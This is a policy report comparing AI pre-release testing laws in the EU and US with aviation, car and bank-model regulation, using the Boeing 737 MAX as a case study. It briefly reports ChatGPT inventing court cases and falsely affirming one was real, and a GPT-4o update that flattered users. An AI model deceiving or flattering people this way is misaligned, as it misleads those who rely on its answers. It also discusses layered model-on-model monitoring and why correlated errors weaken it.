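No American law required OpenAI to let outsiders test ChatGPT Health before its launch. The laws on powerful general-purpose models concern catastrophes, so they would not have covered a faulty crisis banner.

### Testing, publishing, audits and permission

A law can require a developer to test a model, to publish something about the tests, to let an outsider audit the company, or to get permission before release. Lawmakers have mostly chosen publication:

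| Rules | Testing | Publication | Outside audit | Permission to release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Required for the most powerful models | Mostly reports to regulators | Not in the Act; its code of practice expects outside evaluators, with exceptions | No |
| California's SB 53 | As the company's own framework provides | A framework, and a report by the day of release | No | No |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Much as in California | Much as in California | No | No |
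| Illinois' SB 315, in stages from January 2027 | Much as in California | Much as in California | Yearly, from January 2028 | No |
| US federal review | Voluntary | None | Voluntary testing by the government | No |

The European Union comes closest to a plain duty to test. Since August 2025, the AI Act has required developers of models with "systemic risk" to evaluate them, try to break their safeguards, reduce the risks they find and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that a model poses such a risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Companies can comply by following a voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed and Meta has refused to sign. Signatories send the EU's AI Office a safety report on each such model, normally before release, but they don't have to wait for an answer. The European Commission can later make a company restrict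 or withdraw a model and fine the company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover.

*California SB 53* (AGORA, 2025) requires a company to publish its report "before, or concurrently with" the release. The main duties fall on developers with revenue above $500 million whose models took more than 10²⁶ calculations to train. These developers must publish and follow a safety framework and, for each new model, summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and how far outsiders took part. The law sets no minimum number of tests or days of testing.

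If SB 53 had applied to GPT-4o in May 2024, OpenAI would have had to publish a summary of its tests on launch day instead of months later. But the law would not have given testers more time, because nine days of testing would have been legal as long as OpenAI's own framework allowed it.

The penalties are also small: a company that breaks its own framework faces a fine of up to $1 million per violation. The developer in the earlier invented example lost $10 million for each week of delay, so the maximum fine equals its losses from about 17 hours of delay. A company can also loosen its framework, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

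SB 53 defines a catastrophe as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage, through weapons, crimes the model commits on its own, or loss of control. That definition doesn't cover a chatbot that gives bad advice to suicidal teenagers one at a time, even if it does this with many of them. The New York and Illinois laws have a similarly narrow focus, and only each state's attorney general can enforce them, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*.

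In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required safeguards and risk assessments, subject to outside auditing, before release. According to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, it would also have banned releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, and the committee describes the later bill, SB 53, as "much narrower than its predecessor".

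In July 2026, Illinois became the first state to require an independent audit of large developers, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). DLA Piper (2026) finds the three state laws otherwise very similar. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) reports that the audits and the duty to have a framework both start in January 2028. The auditor will check whether the company meets its obligations, which are largely promises the company wrote itself. The audit is yearly, so a company that launches a model every month could release a dozen between audits.

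California has since passed a law to improve the supply of auditors. By 2028 the state must set criteria for designating organisations as competent to assess AI risks. But the law, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), does not require developers to hire a designated organisation before releasing a model. An audit mainly helps a developer who is sued over harm, because the court can take it into account, though it does not settle the case.

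### Federal review by invitation

In June 2026 President Trump ordered officials to set up a voluntary review of the most powerful models. Cooley's *AI Executive Order Creates Voluntary Framework for Frontier Models* (2026) explains that the National Security Agency uses classified tests of hacking ability to decide which models are covered, and that their developers can then give the government up to 30 days with a model before sharing it with other trusted partners. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) stresses that the order rules out using this arrangement to create any mandatory licence.

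The length of the review was negotiated. A May draft allowed 90 days, while some industry officials wanted 14, according to BGR Group's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). Neither figure seems to be based on an estimate of how long the tests take.

The administration finished the framework in August but decided not to publish it. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that the framework covers only closed models and explicitly does not restrict open ones after release. This seems backwards, because a review before release matters most when nobody can recall the model afterwards.

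Two other federal arrangements also depend on the companies' consent. CAISI, the government's testing centre, added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to its testing agreements in May. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* says these agreements support "voluntary product improvements", so companies do not have to fix the faults CAISI finds. In September, six large AI companies signed an accord with Trump that calls for internal controls, an independent outside auditor and oversight by a board committee. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* notes that the accord creates no new regulatory requirements.

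None of these American or European rules requires a developer to get permission before releasing a general-purpose model. China comes much closer to requiring this. Since 2023, companies there have had to pass a security assessment and register with the internet regulator before offering many chatbots to the public, though the assessment is largely about politically forbidden and other illegal content.

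### Aircraft, cars and bank models

Governments have regulated other risky products for decades, and they have not settled on one method:

| | Who tests | Who decides on release | What happens afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airliners | Mostly the maker, under rules agreed with the regulator | The regulator | Makers report faults; the regulator can order repairs or ground the fleet |
| Cars in the United States | The maker | The maker | The regulator tests some cars and can order a recall |
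| Models used by banks | The bank's developers, then separate validators | Usually the bank | The bank keeps checking results; supervisors inspect its work |
| Language models in the United States | The developer, with outsiders by invitation | The developer | The developer can change or withdraw a closed model; some incidents must go to state authorities |

An aircraft maker and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) first agree which rules a new design must meet and how the maker will prove that it does. The maker then runs most of the tests and calculations. FAA engineers review the results or delegate the review to employees of the maker who are authorised to act for the agency. FAA pilots also fly the aircraft. The agency issues a certificate only after these steps, and airlines cannot carry passengers in the aircraft until it does.

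American car makers certify their own cars. The law sets standards for things like brakes and crash protection, and the maker declares that its cars meet them. The regulator does not approve a car before sale, but it buys some from dealers and tests them. If a safety defect comes to light, the maker has to notify the owners and repair it free of charge. (Critics who say that nobody would let a company sell a car with unreliable brakes are describing a decision that American law leaves to the company.)

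A power of recall works only if somebody reports the defect. General Motors employees knew for about a decade that a faulty ignition switch could shut off the engine and disable the airbags, but the company did not begin its recall until 2014. Its compensation fund eventually accepted claims for 124 deaths. Recall is therefore a poor substitute for testing when the maker learns of a fault before anyone else and has the least to gain from admitting it.

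Banks use mathematical models to price loans and estimate losses. Under guidance that American regulators issued in 2011, people who did not build a model should check it before the bank relies on it. They examine the theory and data behind the model and compare its predictions with what later happened. They should also have enough authority to make the developers change the model. The guidance also covers models bought from other companies, so a bank should not rely on the seller's tests alone.

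Validators inside a company can still yield to pressure. In January 2012, JPMorgan Chase approved a new model that roughly halved the reported risk of a portfolio while the bank was exceeding its risk limits. After the portfolio lost about $6 billion, the bank's own inquiry found that the review of the model had not been rigorous enough and that a spreadsheet had divided by a sum instead of an average.

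### The Boeing 737 MAX

The FAA had to approve the Boeing 737 MAX before airlines could fly passengers in it, and did so in March 2017. Two of the aircraft crashed, one in October 2018 and the other in March 2019, killing 346 people in total.

Commercial pressure shaped the Boeing 737 MAX from the start. In December 2010 Airbus launched the A320neo, a version of its best-selling jet with engines that burned much less fuel. Boeing had been considering an entirely new aircraft, but in July 2011 American Airlines, a loyal Boeing customer, ordered 260 jets from Airbus. Within weeks Boeing decided to put new engines on the 737, a design from the 1960s.

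The larger engines changed how the aircraft handled, so Boeing added software called MCAS that could push the nose down without the pilot's command. The software relied on one sensor at a time, though the aircraft had two. Boeing later made MCAS considerably more powerful, but important FAA staff did not learn of the change, and the pilots' manual did not explain the software. Boeing wanted to spare airlines the cost of simulator training, and had agreed to give Southwest Airlines a $1 million discount per aircraft if such training proved necessary.

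On 29 October 2018, a false sensor reading set off MCAS, an automatic flight-control system, on a Lion Air Boeing 737 MAX in Indonesia. The plane crashed, killing all 189 people on board. An FAA analysis that December estimated that the 737 MAX fleet could suffer about 15 more crashes over its lifetime if Boeing did not fix the fault. The FAA let the planes keep flying while Boeing worked on new software. An Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed in the same way on 10 March 2019, killing 157 people. The FAA grounded the fleet three days later, after most other countries had done so.

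An international panel of aviation authorities reported that October that Boeing had never presented MCAS to the FAA as one complete function in its certification documents. The panel also found signs of undue pressure on Boeing employees who acted as FAA delegates. In its final report of September 2020, the House transportation committee blamed Boeing's technical assumptions and secrecy, competition with Airbus, and "grossly insufficient oversight" by the FAA. The committee cited an internal Boeing survey from 2016 in which 39% of the delegates who answered said they had perceived undue pressure.

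Boeing rewrote MCAS so that it compares both sensors and cannot keep overriding the pilot, and pilots now train for it in a simulator. A law passed in December 2020 requires the FAA to approve individual delegates, forbids companies from interfering with their work, and makes manufacturers disclose more about critical systems. The aircraft returned to service in the United States after 20 months.

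All three parts of the critics' claim are well documented in Boeing's case. A rival's product put the company under pressure, the pressure affected how it designed and presented the aircraft, and the testing missed a fatal fault. Certification took about five years, so the fault wasn't missed for lack of time. The FAA was judging a system it only partly understood, with help from Boeing employees. A government that licensed language models by reading the developers' own system cards would be in much the same position.

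Approval of the Boeing 737 MAX gave passengers false assurance because too few independent people had tested the part that failed. The case doesn't discredit approval in general, since airline travel under this system is extremely safe and regulators could ground the entire fleet once they understood the danger.

### When the duty falls on the user

Lawyers use language models for high-stakes work, but the models don't have to pass any test before release. Courts instead hold lawyers responsible for what they file. In *Mata v. Avianca*, the best-known American case, two lawyers submitted a brief in 2023 that relied on court decisions ChatGPT had invented. One of them had asked the chatbot whether a case was real, and it had answered that it was. The judge fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000.

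The problem has grown since. By the end of 2025, a worldwide database kept by the researcher Damien Charlotin listed more than 700 cases of AI-invented material, and the total has surely risen. Many of the cases involve people who represented themselves, and the database counts only cases that somebody noticed. In July 2025 a federal judge in Alabama removed three lawyers from a case and publicly reprimanded them, reasoning that fines were not deterring anyone.

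Such sanctions have not stopped the errors, but they do limit the damage, because the opposing lawyer has a strong incentive to check citations and can look one up in minutes. A patient who asks a chatbot about chest pain has no professional training and no opponent checking the answer. Making the user responsible is therefore reasonable when the user is a lawyer, but it does very little to protect the patient. It also leaves the company that built the chatbot with little reason to test it for longer, since the lawyer pays the fine.

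### What carries over to language models

Independent testing is the easiest requirement to copy from other industries. The banking rule that nobody validates their own model can apply to any kind of model, and outside partners already find faults that developers miss.

AI law should also adopt incident reporting from other high-risk industries, but the current requirements are limited. Illinois will require developers to report critical incidents within 72 hours, according to the Illinois Senate GOP's *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026), while California allows 15 days. Both require a report within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. California exempts the reports from its public records law and will publish only anonymised summaries once a year. Aviation investigators publish detailed accounts of what went wrong so that every manufacturer can check its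 own aircraft. A yearly summary may not give AI developers enough detail to write a test for the same problem.

A closed model is easier to recall than a car. OpenAI rolled back a GPT-4o update that made the model flatter users in about a day, whereas car owners may take years to bring a recalled car to a dealer. Developers can also be held liable, as carmakers are, provided that victims can show what the chatbot told them and that courts accept claims against the developer.

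Other features of these industries apply poorly to language models. An aircraft stays largely the same after it leaves the factory, and its maker needs approval for a major change, whereas a chatbot's maker may alter its instructions every week. An aircraft also has a defined use, while people use the same chatbot for help with tax returns and panic attacks.

Agreed failure rates are the hardest feature to transfer. The FAA expects a failure that would destroy an airliner to occur no more than about once in a billion flight hours. By the rule of three, testers would need 3 billion hours without a failure to show that rate directly. Engineers calculate the rate instead. If a sensor fails once in 100,000 hours and a second one fails independently, both will fail in the same hour about once in 10 billion hours. The calculation depends on having a second sensor, so it mattered a great deal that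 MCAS used only one.

A developer can try something similar by having one language model check another. Suppose each misses one dangerous request in 1,000. If their mistakes were independent, both would miss only one in a million. But models trained on similar text tend to make similar mistakes. If the second model misses half of what the first one misses, both miss one in 2,000. Nobody yet knows how to predict how much two models' mistakes will overlap on requests that testers haven't thought of.

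### Proposals for a gate before release

The most direct proposal in Congress is the American AI Security Act, which a Democrat and a Republican introduced in the House on 10 November 2026. Developers would have to give the NSA access to covered models before release, and again after substantial changes. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, the agency would have 30 days, extendable by another 30, to look for abilities that could help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. The developer would generally have to carry out the NSA's recommendations before release, but could release the model anyway if the government missed its deadline. This protects companies from delays, but it would also let them release models before the review was finished if the agency had too few staff to meet the deadline.

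Opponents of such a licence argue that it would let China catch up, and the same worry contributed to Trump's decision to withdraw an earlier version of his voluntary order, according to Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers*. A licence would delay releases, but it may set companies back less than it seems. A company that releases a model every eight weeks could keep that pace under a four-week review, with each release coming four weeks later, because it can build the next model during the review. This assumes that its staff can keep using the model under review for their research. The current voluntary framework would restrict their access, which could delay the next model as well.

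Anthropic has drafted a milder bill that would require developers to test their models and let registered outside evaluators review them regularly. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) explains that the government could stop a release only by persuading a federal judge that the release posed a near-term risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or doing over $1 billion of damage. No incident the companies have disclosed has done that much harm. Requiring a judge's approval would protect developers from arbitrary bans, but the threshold is so high that a judge would almost never block a release, and never over the faults that families have sued about.

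Some researchers propose that developers write a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Britain began requiring them for offshore oil platforms after a fire on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988. The method suits language models because it does not prescribe fixed tests, and reviewers can challenge any weak step in the argument. But writing a safety case can become a paperwork exercise. After a British Nimrod military aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board, an official review found that the people who wrote its safety case had missed the danger, largely because they had assumed from the start that the aircraft was safe.

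Amodei has called for embedded evaluators, who would see a model long before its launch, so a rival's announcement could not cut their access to a few days. However, they could become as dependent on their hosts as Boeing's delegates were. METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack already used about $400,000 of free computing credits from OpenAI, according to an article on the California State Senate's *California is deciding who may verify AI* page. SB 813 partly addresses this problem. Designated evaluators may accept market rates from the company they assess, but their pay must not depend on the result.

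A minimum testing window is simpler. If every developer had to give outsiders 30 days with the final model, no company could gain customers by cutting that time to five. This rule would have helped the GPT-4o testers. But the number of days is a poor measure of how thorough testing is, so the rule would also have to guarantee a level of access, and somebody would have to decide which updates count as new models.

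All of these proposals could protect the largest companies, which can afford auditors and delays that would ruin a small rival. Revenue thresholds like California's $500 million address much of this problem. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reports that the public and much of the industry do not know which models the federal framework covers or who gets early access to them. This secrecy puts a company that was not invited to the White House at a further disadvantage, because it cannot plan for rules that its competitors have read.

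As of early December, Congress had not agreed on what a final AI law should contain or whether it should override state laws (Associated Press, *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms*, 2026). A Senate draft reported in September would override state laws and give the federal government power to block unsafe models (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026). Anthropic's bill would also override some state rules on outside evaluation. If Congress kept the override but dropped the power to block models, developers could have fewer duties than Illinois law already imposes.
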